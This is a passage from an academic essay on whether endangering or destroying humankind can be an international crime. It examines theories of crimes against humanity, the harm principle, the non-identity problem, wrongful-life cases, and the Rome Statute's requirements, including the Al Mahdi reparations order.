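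Geras mainly objects that May's limits are arbitrary. He imagines a policeman who kidnaps someone off the street and tortures the person to death over several days, for no reason connected with race or religion. In his view, this attacks the victim's humanity no less than a racist murder would. He also does not see why a possible injustice to the defendant has to be balanced by an injustice to the international community, when there is already a grave injustice to the victim. He suspects that May started from existing law and looked for a principle to match it.

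May has a practical reason for his limits, since governments would resist a court that could take over any murder case. Geras accepts that an international court cannot deal with every isolated crime and that national courts usually should, but he denies that this makes isolated crimes different in kind. His criticism therefore also applies to Macleod, who assumes a difference in kind at the start and then looks for something large enough to explain it.

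Renzo (2010), in *A Criticism of the International Harm Principle*, argues that the principle also fails to explain why crimes against humanity must be group-based. If the test is whether an attack affects international peace, some attacks will qualify even though the attackers belong to no state and do not care which group their victims come from. May would not want to call these crimes against humanity. Renzo concludes that it is a mistake to treat crime as a kind of harm, and that a theory of accountability should replace this approach.

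The consequence that is a problem for May is, however, an advantage when the danger is extinction. A virus or a machine could kill everyone, whatever their religion, without any government being involved. The doubts about remote atrocities also no longer apply, since people in Sweden and Zimbabwe are both in danger. The lack of actual harm may not matter either. Renzo points out that May could drop the claim that a risk is itself a harm and still cover risky conduct, because the domestic harm principle usually covers conduct that risks harming others.

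So May's principle, without its group requirement, would support an international crime for the near miss. But the people at risk are the Swedes, the Zimbabweans and everyone else, each of whom could die. "Humanity" is then a convenient word for all of them, and the principle works equally well without a collective victim. Geras mentions one way a harm might fall on humanity in general, which is by terrorising human beings as such. A public threat to release the virus could do that, but a gamble nobody hears about could not.

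### Accountability without a collective victim

Luban's theory, in which political organisation turns against the people it should protect, does not require a collective victim. Renzo (2012), in *Crimes Against Humanity and the Limits of International Criminal Law*, notes that the political theorist Richard Vernon independently reached a similar view, and finds that view largely convincing as a description of the law since Nuremberg. On this view, the victims are the people who suffer the attack. Everyone else shares an interest in repressing such crimes but need not have lost anything.

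Duff's theory relies even less on harm. Renzo illustrates its starting point with a university teacher who must answer to his colleagues for following the department's rules but not for neglecting his sick parents, while his family may ask about the parents but not about a late funding application. In the same way, citizens must answer to one another for wrongs that violate the basic values of their political community. A murder is a public wrong because the murderer must answer to the public for it, whether or not it made the public worse off.

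In later work, Duff suggested that the worst crimes might make a person answerable to humanity. Renzo goes further and argues that theft is wrong only where people have a system of private property, while torture and rape would be wrong even if there were no state. On his view, we owe it to others as human beings not to do these things, so we must answer for them to other human beings. If that is right, a single rape by one man acting alone is a crime against humanity. Present law is much narrower. The United Nations War Crimes Commission excluded isolated offences from the start, in a definition that Shahabuddeen quotes.

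Duff doubts Luban's account, and the answerability theory suggests why. Luban starts from an interest that all human beings share, but an interest in someone's conduct does not confer the authority to judge it. A man's creditors have an interest in his staying sober, but they cannot put him on trial for drinking. Luban needs something that turns the shared interest into a right to demand an answer. Duff's theory supplies a relationship that could do this, if humankind is enough of a community for its members to hold one another to account.

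Renzo's examples do not quite establish this. Departments and families have shared practices and people who can ask questions with some hope of a reply, while humankind has a few courts with limited powers. Renzo also warns that the role that gives someone a duty need not be the role that makes him answerable for it, which is how he explains why a murderer must answer to his fellow citizens even though the duty not to murder does not come from citizenship. But if the two roles can differ, owing a duty to people as human beings does not prove that we must answer to all of humankind for breaking it. Renzo replies that nobody has given a good reason to exclude humankind, but this shifts the burden of proof without answering the main question.

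For the near miss, answerability is still more promising than injury to a group. A drunk driver on an empty road owes other citizens an answer although he has hit nobody, and a developer who gambles with everyone's life could owe one to everyone. Renzo's definition of a crime against humanity is narrower, since it requires a violation of someone's basic human rights. Whether the developer violates such a right depends on whether people have a right not to be exposed to risk, as Renzo notes some other philosophers believe. If they do, the near miss wrongs each of eight billion people. The developer could reply that the benefits justified the risk. If they were right, Renzo would say that no one's humanity had been denied, because he counts a justified act against a right as an infringement and not as a violation. Whether the act was justified would depend on the size of the risk and the benefit.

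### Schmitt's warning

Each of these theories requires someone to act in humanity's name, whether as its representative, its protector or the community that demands an answer. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, warned against this in *The Concept of the Political* (1932), writing that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. He argued that a state claiming to fight for humanity uses a word that belongs to everyone against a particular enemy. The enemy then seems to stand outside humanity, and the war against him can become more inhuman than an ordinary one.

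Schmitt's warning does not depend on his politics, though they are a reason to distrust his motives. It applies most directly to theories that treat humankind as the victim. If Erdemović attacked humanity as a whole, it is tempting to see him as its enemy. His judges had already decided that his life and his victims' lives did not have equal weight.

Luban takes the danger seriously. In a later essay on the "enemy of all humanity", he argues that the label is acceptable only if it leads to a fair trial. A court that tries someone treats him as a human being who can give reasons and answer for what he did. It also has to face that an ordinary human being was capable of the crime. This is a good reply for Srebrenica, where the killing was over and had to be judged. It is weaker for a catastrophe that has to be stopped in advance, since a government that says a rival's laboratory endangers humankind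 may want to bomb it long before any trial. A careful definition of the offence would reduce that risk, because the government would at least have to say what the rival had done.

### The loss of self-government

Schmitt's warning is also relevant to the remaining test case, because people who take control of humankind's affairs are likely to say they are acting for humankind. Suppose a small group takes control permanently but kills nobody, feeds everyone and leaves private life alone. Luban's theory is about atrocities and persecution, so it does not cover a bloodless takeover. May's security principle does not apply either, since people keep their physical security and subsistence.

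One way to describe the wrong is that the group has violated the right of each of eight billion people to take part in government. Renzo's theory could then cover the case if that right is basic. He usually treats basic rights as protecting a minimally decent life, which people might well have under a mild and permanent ruler. But he also mentions the philosopher Henry Shue's definition, under which a right is basic if people need it to enjoy their other rights. Political participation has a strong claim to be basic in that sense, because people who have no say in government keep their other rights only as long as the rulers allow it.

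Counting the rights that individuals lose would miss part of the harm, however. Many people already live under governments they cannot vote out or criticise. The takeover would barely change their daily political position, so the count would show little or no loss for them. Yet they too would lose something, because the takeover would be permanent, unlike ordinary dictatorships. Even in a democracy, each person has only a tiny share in collective decisions, and adding up those shares seems a poor way to measure the loss of the ability to decide anything together.

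International law already recognises that a group can hold a right to self-government. The two United Nations human rights covenants of 1966 both give peoples the right of self-determination. The covenant on civil and political rights separately gives individual citizens the right to vote and take part in public affairs. When the chief of the Lubicon Lake Band, an Indigenous community in Canada, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, the committee held in 1990 that an individual could not claim to be the victim of a breach of the right of self-determination, because the right belongs to peoples. It considered the complaint under other articles.

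This supports a collective interest better than anything in the Erdemović judgment does, but the interest belongs to individual peoples rather than to humankind. Humankind has never governed itself as one body, so it has no self-government to lose. A worldwide takeover would make victims of many peoples, but not obviously of humankind as well.

A permanent worldwide takeover would destroy perhaps one thing that only humankind as a whole can lose, the safeguard of having some peoples who govern themselves. As long as some do, others can learn from them, flee to them or ask them for help. A country can recover from tyranny partly because the rest of the world is not under the same tyrant. Like Arendt's diversity, this safeguard is a feature of the whole population and not of any one person or people. A legislature could still define most of the offence by the individuals and peoples who lose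 their political rights. It would need humankind as the victim mainly to explain the harm to people who already had no such rights in practice and have now lost the chance of getting them.

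## The harm principle and people who do not yet exist

A legislature can create an offence that has no individual victim, but it still has to justify sending people to prison for it. In English-speaking countries, the usual justification starts from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that society may rightly use power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others".

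The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the principle a weaker form in *Harm to Others* (1984). He held that preventing harm to others is always a good reason for a prohibition, but that there can be other good reasons, such as preventing serious offence. Edwards points out in *Harm Principles* that Mill's principle is a constraint, so the state may not impose a prohibition that doesn't aim to prevent harm to others, whereas Feinberg's leaves open whether something else might justify it. The difference hardly matters for the near miss, but it matters a great deal for the delayed harm, because there it is hard to show that the act harms anyone.

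### Harm as a wrongful setback

In Feinberg's sense, people have an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. An earthquake or a plague can cause enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but Feinberg notes that in law the term usually applies only when a person invades an interest. For the harm principle, he requires both a setback to someone's interests and a violation of that person's rights. Losing customers to a better bakery is only a setback. If you break a promise to me and by luck I end up better off, you have wronged me without setting back my interests.

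Feinberg's principle covers public as well as private harm, although this definition seems to require a particular person who has lost something. One tax evader or smuggler may leave nobody noticeably poorer, yet such conduct damages institutions that everybody relies on. Feinberg also deals with harms that accumulate, such as car exhaust, which does no damage when it comes from one car but makes people ill when it comes from a million. He would have an authority decide how much pollution is tolerable and share out permission to produce it. Those who exceed their share then do wrong, even if their own fumes would have hurt nobody.

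The same reasoning would apply if ten developers each ran a 1-in-100,000 risk of killing everyone. Each could call its own contribution negligible, but together they would create as much danger as there was in the near miss. The untraceable deaths are less of a problem for the harm principle than for negligence law, because a legislature needs to know only that a kind of conduct kills people, not which people it kills.

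Mill's wording covers near misses, since he wrote that conduct leaves the sphere of liberty when it causes "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", whether to an individual or to the public. Feinberg adds that the graver the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be before the state may intervene, although the usefulness of the activity counts against intervention. With eight billion lives at stake, a chance of 1 in 10,000 is more than enough to justify intervention unless the benefits are extraordinary. The developer will say that they are, and the harm principle gives no way to weigh cures for diseases against a small chance of extinction. But it allows a legislature to decide that question and punish people who take the risk anyway.

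### Collective interests in the German theory

German criminal lawyers reach much the same conclusion by asking which good an offence protects. Roxin, in *The Legislation Critical Concept of Goods-in-law under Scrutiny*, describes the harm principle as related to this theory, and he likewise accepts punishing people for endangering a good as well as for damaging it. His definition of these goods includes a working state system, so it can cover collective goods such as an honest judiciary.

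Scholars disagree about how far collective goods must serve individuals. Roxin agrees with another German criminal lawyer, Helmut Frister, that damage to a private good directly restricts one person's opportunities, while damage to a public good indirectly restricts everyone's. He also approves of a test from his colleague Luís Greco, under which lawyers may not claim that an offence protects a collective good if damage to that good always involves damage to an individual one. Honest courts pass the test, because a bribe can corrupt them even if neither party to the case loses anything by it. "Public health" looks more doubtful, since it may be no more than the health of many individuals. Hörnle prefers separate theories for collective interests, violent attacks and interference with individual rights.

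The survival of humankind does poorly on Greco's test, because a virus that killed everyone would destroy eight billion individual lives. Humankind could in theory end without damage to any individual if everyone freely chose not to have children, but no sensible legislature would criminalise that choice. Greco's test therefore suggests treating the near miss as an endangerment of life on a very large scale. This would not weaken the prosecutor's case, because life is the least disputed good in the theory.

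The theory has less authority than its followers would like. In 2008 the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the ban on sex between brothers and sisters, holding that the elected legislature decides which interests the criminal law protects. Stuckenberg (2013), in *The Constitutional Deficiencies of the German Rechtsgutslehre*, defends the court on this point, although he finds its reasons for upholding the ban very poor. He argues that calling something a legal good only records a value judgment and supplies no standard for making one. Roxin replies that the highest legal principles must be abstract and that his own principle has given clear answers in several current disputes. Both men's views would permit an offence of risking everyone's life, so their disagreement matters little here.

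In the incest case, the court accepted the prevention of hereditary illness in children as one of the ban's aims. Winfried Hassemer, the only criminal lawyer among the judges, dissented and considered that aim illegitimate. The aim is odd because the child of a brother and sister could not have had other parents. If people obey the ban, that child never exists, so the ban can't improve the child's health.

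### Depletion and the non-identity problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains it with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A community chooses to deplete certain natural resources rather than conserve them. For about two centuries people live slightly better than they would have under conservation, and after that they live much worse, though their lives remain worth living. Most people feel the community has treated its distant descendants badly.

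But a policy on natural resources also affects who those descendants will be, because it affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child from a different egg and sperm would have been a different person, and even a brief delay in conception probably changes which sperm reaches the egg. After two centuries or more, probably nobody alive in the depleted world would have been born under the other policy. Parfit asked how many of us could honestly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

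A woman born 250 years after the community chose depletion would never have existed if it had chosen otherwise. Whether depletion made her worse off depends on how her life compares with the one she would otherwise have had, and she would have had none. Her life is hard but worth living, so depletion has not made her worse off. The same is true of everyone else born at that time. If an act can be wrong only by being bad for somebody, the community seems to have done nothing wrong.

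A few philosophers accept this conclusion, but most reject it and look for a mistake in the argument. Lawyers have the same reason to look for one, since Feinberg's definition of harm also requires a setback to someone's interests.

### Who would suffer from the delayed harm

An act can harm someone born long after it, so distance in time is not itself the difficulty. Parfit imagines someone leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. If the child would still have existed without the glass, and would have walked through the wood unhurt, then leaving it there plainly harmed her.

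In the delayed harm, an act makes the Earth uninhabitable 200 years later. Some of the people alive then might be like the child in the wood. This is plausible if the act is small and secret, such as burying one device, although even a small act has side effects that spread over two centuries. If the act is launching a major industry, it will have changed everybody's daily life, and the people who die will owe their existence to it. A man who dies at forty in the catastrophe may have had forty good years that he would not have had otherwise.

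If humankind would otherwise have lasted for thousands of years, the people who would have lived after the Earth becomes uninhabitable may far outnumber those alive when it happens. Because these people will never exist, they have no lives that the catastrophe could make worse and no rights that anyone could violate, so they are not victims, even unidentified ones.

A continuing duty to monitor and undo a danger is a practical solution to part of the problem. It avoids the non-identity problem once the people in danger exist, provided that someone can still undo the danger and whoever owes the duty still exists. Suppose the company that buried the device still exists after 150 years and could dig it up. By then, many of the people the device threatens are alive, and failing to remove it makes them worse off in the ordinary sense, because removing it would save them.

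### Wronging people without making them worse off

One reply to Parfit is that you can wrong people without leaving them worse off. The philosopher James Woodward gives the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved the man's life, but the airline still violated his right to equal treatment. People who die when the Earth becomes uninhabitable could similarly say that whoever caused it violated their right to life, even if they would never have been born without the same act.

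This seems right as a moral judgment, but Feinberg's definition of harm requires a setback as well as a wrong. Anyone who accepts that definition and treats Mill's principle as a constraint therefore can't use the criminal law against a wrong without a setback. The airline example also differs from Parfit's case, because the airline could have respected this man's right by selling him the ticket. The community in Parfit's example could not have given the people born under depletion a better world, because under conservation they would not have existed.

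The philosopher Rahul Kumar instead uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that we wrong people when we treat them in ways we could not justify to them by principles nobody could reasonably reject. In *Risking Future Generations*, Kumar (2018) discusses another of Parfit's cases, in which a community buries nuclear waste for the sake of a slightly higher standard of living. Centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of forty. Kumar argues that the community did not need to know who those people would be, because moral principles have to be justifiable to "standpoints", meaning the reasons that people in a certain position typically have. Anyone who lives above nuclear waste has a reason not to want the radiation.

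Kumar thinks the community wrongs these people even if the earthquake never comes. A driver who speeds past a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle wrongs them both, even if nobody is hurt. On his account, risk depends on what the person taking it could know at the time, and luck does not cancel it. If he is right, the developer in the near miss has wronged everyone alive. Kumar insists that we owe these duties to people, and do not just have duties about them, because we usually give duties to people priority over other considerations. If our duties to future generations are owed to nobody, the economic interests of the living may seem to come first.

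Other philosophers doubt that Kumar's argument fully succeeds. Katz, in *Contractualism, Person-Affecting Wrongness and the Non-identity Problem* (2018), agrees that contractualists can leave personal identity out of their reasoning about principles, but thinks this shows only that the act is wrong, not that it wrongs anyone in particular. *Navigating Nonidentity* distinguishes two versions of the approach, one in which the type of person has the reasons and one in which individuals have them because they belong to the type, and finds that neither is compatible with Scanlon's theory. The trouble is that we cannot owe a justification to a type, and an actual individual has an excellent reason to accept the policy that brought her into existence.

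These objections matter less to a legislature than to a philosopher, because a statute can forbid burying the waste without settling who is owed the duty. For extinction, a more important limit of Kumar's approach is that he requires a standpoint to describe people who exist, have existed, or will exist as far as we have reason to believe. That includes the people who die when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, but not the generations that would have followed them, who will never exist.

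### The value of a future that nobody loses

To count the loss of those later generations, we have to accept, as Parfit did, that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon, 2017) describes Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. With today's population, about 80 million people would survive the first war and could start again. If they die too, we also lose all the experiences that later people would have had and all the progress they would have made in knowledge.

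According to total utilitarianism, the best-known theory of this impersonal kind, we should bring about the greatest possible sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. On this view, depletion is wrong because the people in the conserved world would have been better off than the different people in the depleted one. However, the theory also implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members live very well. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers now reply that it is less repugnant than it looks, or that almost every credible theory leads to some version of it.

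The more immediate problem for criminal law is that if preventing happy lives is bad enough to punish, a couple who decide against having children seem to be doing a little of the same thing. A legislature could answer that it will punish only people who take the future away from everyone else, and not people who make a choice about their own families. This is a sensible distinction, but it relies on what the offender does to people who are already alive, not on the value of the lives that never begin.

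Perhaps, then, those already alive are the victims. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. The asteroid would not shorten our lives, yet he thinks many of us would lose interest in what we are doing, including long projects such as the search for a cure for cancer and even some everyday pleasures. He conjectures that much of what we value depends on other people living after us.

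If Scheffler is right, an act that ends the human future sets back the interests of people who exist now, so the non-identity problem does not arise. A law against such an act would satisfy even Mill's constraint. But Scheffler's asteroid arrives within a month of our death, and people may care much less about an end in 200 years. They also have to know about the act to lose heart. Feinberg offers some help, because he argued that a person's interests can be set back after death. On that view, a scientist whose life's work perishes with the Earth has lost something, even if she died content. The law has mostly been reluctant to go so far. In England and the United States, for example, one generally cannot libel the dead.

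McKinnon doubts that international criminal law could rest on an argument like Scheffler's or Parfit's, and bases her own proposed crime on the insecurity of people living in a state of near extinction. None of these arguments is necessary for the near miss, because the developer risks the lives of eight billion existing people. Scheffler's argument also adds little here, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would probably not make anyone give up medical research.

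### Wrongful life and injuries before birth

Courts have met the non-identity problem on a small scale in "wrongful life" claims, in which a disabled child argues that he or she would not have been born but for someone's negligence. In *McKay v Essex Area Health Authority* (1982), a girl was born disabled because her mother had caught German measles during pregnancy. She claimed that the doctor and the health authority had negligently missed the infection, depriving her mother of the chance to have an abortion. The defendants had not caused the disease, and the girl would not have been born if her mother had had an abortion. The English Court of Appeal rejected this part of her case, partly because no court could compare her condition with non-existence and value the difference in money. The High Court of Australia reached a similar conclusion in *Harriton v Stephens* (2006).

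Other courts have tried to avoid comparing life with a disability to never being born. In *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982), a specialist failed to diagnose the hereditary deafness of a couple's first daughter, and they had a second daughter who was also deaf. The California Supreme Court refused the second girl general damages for having been born deaf instead of not at all, but allowed her to recover the extra costs of her deafness. France's highest civil court accepted a disabled child's own claim in 2000, but the legislature reversed this in 2002 with a rule that nobody can claim harm from the mere fact of being born.

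Courts find it easier to recognise a harm when the child could have been born healthy. In *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital* (1977), a hospital had given a thirteen-year-old girl transfusions of incompatible blood. More than eight years later, her daughter was born with injuries as a result. The Illinois Supreme Court let the daughter sue, although she had not yet been conceived at the time of the mistake. The case resembles the example of the broken glass in the wood, and the court did not need to ask whether the mother would have had a different child if the mistake had not happened.

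An English court had to answer that question in *Toombes v Mitchell*. A doctor had failed to advise a woman properly about taking folic acid before she became pregnant, and her daughter Evie was born with a spinal defect. In 2021 the judge found that with the right advice, the mother would have waited and later had a healthy child. That child would have been a different person, but Evie still won. Her claim came under a 1976 statute, which applies when something affects a parent's ability to have "a normal, healthy child" and the child is born disabled. The statute measures the injury against *a* healthy child, not against the life this particular child would have had. This is close to Kumar's idea of a standpoint, and it shows that a legislature can write a law that avoids the non-identity problem.

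The same drafting would help with only some of the people in the delayed harm. Courts have been wary of liability that passes down the generations. In *Enright v. Eli Lilly* (1991), New York's highest court rejected the claim of a girl whose grandmother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, because it wanted to keep liability within manageable limits. A delay of 200 years spans about eight generations. All these claims also require a live birth, so they can't include anyone whom extinction prevents from being born. And they provide compensation after an injury, whereas someone who sues today on behalf of future generations usually wants to prevent the injury.

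Criminal courts have imposed a similar condition. A man in England stabbed a pregnant woman, whose baby was born too early and died after about four months. In 1997 the House of Lords held that this could be manslaughter, although the child was not yet a person in English law at the time of the attack. The prosecution still depended on the child's birth and death, but an offence of endangering humankind could be modelled on drunk driving, which can be charged without either.

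## What the Rome Statute requires of an international crime

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), is the nearest thing the world has to an international criminal code. It gives the court power over genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its preamble refers to "present and future generations" (International Criminal Court, 2021), but a preamble does not create an offence. A prosecutor who wanted to charge the developer in the near miss would have to show that the conduct met the definition of one of those four crimes.

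### The elements of a crime against humanity

Under Article 7, the defendant must have committed one of eleven listed kinds of act, such as murder, extermination or torture. The act must form part of a "widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population", and the defendant must know about the attack. An attack is a course of conduct in which people repeatedly commit listed acts in line with the policy of a state or an organisation. It need not be military.

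The definition therefore involves victims twice, in the defendant's own act and in the wider attack it forms part of. For murder, the International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, which lists what a prosecutor must prove for each offence, requires that the defendant killed at least one person or caused a death. "Other inhumane acts" require great suffering or serious injury, so exposing people to a risk is not enough.

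Extermination requires more deaths but less detail about them. The Case Matrix Network, which helps lawyers work on international crimes, defines it as killing one or more people as part of a mass killing of civilians. Someone can also commit it indirectly, for example by depriving a population of food and medicine. The elements do not require a list of the dead, and in 2004 the appeal judges of the international tribunal for Rwanda confirmed, in the case of the pastor Elizaphan Ntakirutimana and his son, that a prosecutor need not name or describe the people killed.

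| Element | What the prosecutor has to prove | Real victims? | Named victims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | The defendant caused at least one death | Yes | Usually, to pin down the killing |
| Extermination | The defendant caused at least one death within a mass killing | Yes, many | No |
| Other inhumane acts | The defendant intentionally caused great suffering or serious injury | Yes | Usually, to pin down the injury |
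| Attack on a civilian population | People repeatedly committed listed acts against civilians | Yes | No |
| Widespread or systematic | The attack was large in scale or organised | Yes, through the attack | No |
| Policy | A state or organisation promoted or encouraged the attack | No | No |
| Knowledge | The defendant knew of the attack or meant to further it | No | No |

The policy element excludes most accidents. The Elements of Crimes require the state or organisation to "actively promote or encourage" the attack. In exceptional cases, a deliberate failure to act can meet this requirement, but only if it is consciously aimed at encouraging the attack. A court may not infer a policy from inaction alone, so neglecting to regulate a dangerous laboratory does not amount to a policy of attacking civilians.

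The meaning of "organisation" is less clear. In 2010, a majority of the judges deciding whether to authorise the investigation in Kenya thought that a group need not resemble a state if it was capable of acts that infringe basic human values. Judge Kaul dissented because he thought the group had to be more like a state. On the majority's view, a company or a doomsday cult could qualify.

Suppose such a cult releases a virus to kill everyone, and thousands die before doctors contain it. This fits Article 7 well, because the cult has a policy, its members have killed on a large scale, and "any civilian population" includes every civilian population on Earth. If a scientist acting alone does the same thing and endangers just as many people, the policy element is missing and the ICC probably cannot convict him of a crime against humanity. National courts could still try him for murder.

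### Intent, knowledge and the limits of interpretation

The developer in the near miss was reckless, and recklessness is usually not enough for the ICC. Unless another rule provides otherwise, Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence by meaning to cause it, or by being aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A reckless person is aware only that it might occur. In 2007, a pre-trial chamber in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, read Article 30 to include some conscious risk-taking. Another chamber rejected that reading in 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, and in 2014 the appeal judges in Lubanga's case required virtual certainty.

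A chance of 1 in 10,000 is not virtual certainty. In the case of the untraceable deaths, a company that knows what its product does would meet the standard, because it is virtually certain that people will die and Article 30 does not require it to know who they are. The expected death tolls in the two cases are similar, but only the company that knew would have the required intent.

Some rules set a lower standard. Under Article 28, military commanders can be responsible for their forces' crimes if they should have known about them. A civilian superior is responsible only if he knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The civilian standard is close to recklessness, and it would fit an executive who ignores warnings from his staff. But Article 28 applies only if the subordinates are committing one of the court's crimes or are about to, and engineers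 who build something dangerous in the hope that it will work are not committing such a crime.

A person who means to kill everyone and fails has the necessary intent. Article 25 covers attempts, where someone takes a substantial step towards a crime that does not occur for reasons independent of that person's intentions. Attempted murder is easy to recognise here, but it is harder to say that the murder would have been part of an attack, since an attack consists of several acts "committed" against civilians and the plan failed before anyone suffered. A prosecutor could argue that the defendant attempted the attack as well.

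That argument conflicts with Article 22. Judges must interpret the definition of a crime strictly, may not extend it by analogy, and must resolve any ambiguity in the defendant's favour. The Elements of Crimes repeat the requirement of strict interpretation for crimes against humanity. So a judge who thinks that risking eight billion lives is worse than many of the acts listed in Article 7 still cannot convict on that ground. States could add a new offence, but under Article 24 it would not apply to anything done before it entered into force. Article 22 does not affect whether the conduct is criminal under other international law.

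The court may try only natural persons. If a company caused the catastrophe, the prosecutor would have to choose individual managers or engineers and prove the intent and knowledge of each. This is difficult in a large organisation where one team knows the danger and another makes the decision. The court also normally has jurisdiction only if the conduct took place in a member state or the accused is a citizen of one. Otherwise, the case depends on a non-member state's consent or on the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

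### Genocide and the destruction of everyone

Genocide seems the obvious charge for killing everyone, and it would avoid some of the difficulties with Article 7 because the Rome Statute does not require genocide to be part of a wider attack. The Elements of Crimes require either a manifest pattern of similar conduct or conduct that could itself destroy the group, as releasing a sufficiently deadly virus could.

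The crime of genocide in Article 6 protects only a "national, ethnical, racial or religious group", and the offender must intend to destroy all or part of that group "as such". Humankind is not such a group, because all four kinds are divisions within it. Calling humankind the human race would not solve this, since the Elements of Crimes require each victim to belong to a "particular" group of one of these kinds.

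A reasonable argument on the other side is that intending to kill everyone includes the intent required for genocide. Someone who wants to kill everyone wants to kill all Armenians, all Sikhs and all Navajo, and knows that none of these groups will survive. Since intending to destroy one group is enough, it would be strange if intending to destroy every group were not. But the words "as such" in the definition of genocide suggest that the offender must target people because they belong to the group. Someone who wants to kill everyone because he thinks the planet would be better off without humans does not target Sikhs for being Sikh, and would kill them whatever their religion.

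The argument from the greater number to the smaller seems morally right, but it is a weak basis for a conviction under Article 22, because both readings are plausible and the defendant should get the benefit of the doubt. If the killer works through a list of peoples and plans to destroy each one, the charge of genocide is much stronger.

Under Article 6, imposing measures intended to prevent births within a protected group is genocide if the offender intends to destroy the group, even if nobody dies. Secretly sterilising one ethnic group with a chemical in order to destroy it would therefore be genocide, but sterilising everybody might not be. The prosecutor could still use Article 7, which lists enforced sterilisation without mentioning any particular group, provided that a state or an organisation was behind the act.

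### Offences that look past individual injury

Other parts of the Rome Statute already punish people without proof that anyone was hurt, and the simplest example is incitement to genocide. A person who orders or solicits one of the court's crimes is responsible only if someone then commits or attempts it. Article 25 has no such condition for a person who "directly and publicly incites others to commit genocide", so a speaker can be guilty even if nobody acts on the speech. This exception does not cover incitement to the court's other crimes.

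The prohibition of the crime of aggression protects a state's sovereignty, territory and political independence. Acts of aggression include invasion, bombardment, blockade and annexation by force. A country that surrenders without fighting can still suffer aggression, because the definition covers any occupation that results from an invasion, "however temporary". The definition also covers planning an invasion, but the planner can be guilty only if the invasion takes place. One state must have used armed force against another. Only someone who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime.

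In wars between states, it is a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment" that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The crime is launching the attack, so a commander can be guilty even if the damage never happens. The test is demanding, however, because the commander must know that the attack will cause such damage, not just that it might. The equivalent list for civil wars omits this offence, and nothing like it applies in peacetime, which is one reason for the campaign to add ecocide to the court's crimes.

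The war crime of unlawful experiments requires a result, but that result can be a danger rather than actual harm. A doctor who experiments on people in enemy hands, without a medical reason and against their interests, is guilty if the experiment kills them or seriously endangers their health. This is the closest the Rome Statute comes to a crime of endangerment. But the crime requires an experiment on a particular person, so it would not cover a developer who exposes the whole world to a risk.

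Other war crimes consist of conduct alone, regardless of its result. For example, a commander commits a crime by declaring that his troops will take no prisoners, even if they later take some. In 2017, the member states added the use of microbial or toxin weapons to the list of war crimes. Because using such a weapon is itself the offence, this crime would help in prosecuting a case where nobody can trace the deaths, but only if the user acts in connection with an armed conflict.

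States are evidently willing to punish conduct or the creation of danger at the international level, even when no harm results. Apart from incitement to genocide, however, they have not created such an offence for peacetime. A crime of recklessly endangering humankind would take the same approach but extend it to peacetime and to recklessness, both of which states have mostly left out.

### Al Mahdi and the symbolic euro

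The court has also had to decide who suffers when an offender attacks something that belongs, in a sense, to everyone. In 2012, while armed groups occupied Timbuktu in Mali, Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi organised attacks on nine mausoleums and a mosque door, and took part in five of the attacks. All but one of the ten sites were on the World Heritage List of UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation. Al Mahdi, who was not charged with injuring anyone, pleaded guilty in 2016 to the war crime of attacking protected objects and was sentenced to nine years in prison.

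In its 2017 reparations order in *The Prosecutor v. Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi*, the International Criminal Court recognised harm to the people of Timbuktu, to people throughout Mali and to the international community. The court reasoned that destroying cultural heritage "erases part of the heritage of all humankind", and endorsed an expert's view of the international community as "a collective to which harm was done".

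They then assessed only the harm within Timbuktu. All 139 applications came from there, and UNESCO asked for nothing for itself. The judges thought that repairing the local harm would also address the wider one. They held Al Mahdi liable for 2.7 million euros in total:

- 97,000 euros for the damage to the buildings;
- 2.12 million euros for economic losses that followed;
- 483,000 euros for moral harm, including mental anguish and the disruption of local culture.

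Above this, they awarded one symbolic euro to Mali and another to the international community, with UNESCO as its representative.

How the judges reached these sums is relevant to the untraceable deaths. Two experts had estimated the economic loss at 44.6 million euros. The judges subtracted losses in the capital, the cost of travel to and from Timbuktu, and repair work they had already counted. They then started from a tenth of the remaining loss, because that was the only estimate of how much the destruction of the shrines, as opposed to the occupation in general, had reduced the city's economy. They lowered the figure again because other monuments had also been damaged. They set a sum even though, as they observed, a precise answer would depend on the intentions of tourists nobody could identify.

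The judges based their figure for moral harm on an expert's calculation. The expert had taken an earlier award of 23,000 dollars for a damaged monument in Eritrea and multiplied it by nineteen, to allow for ten buildings, nine of them with World Heritage status. The judges adjusted the result for inflation and for the disruption of culture, which they admitted nobody could measure objectively.

The judges were also willing to compensate people whose names they did not know. Timbuktu had about 70,000 inhabitants, and the applicants were a small fraction of those harmed. The defence argued that the court had to identify the eligible victims before it could assess their harm, but the judges refused to rely only on individual applications. They ordered collective programmes for the city and individual payments for two groups, people whose livelihoods depended entirely on the shrines and people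 whose ancestors' graves the attackers had damaged. The court's Trust Fund for Victims would later check who belonged to these groups. In 2018, the appeal judges changed some details of this screening but left most of the order in place.

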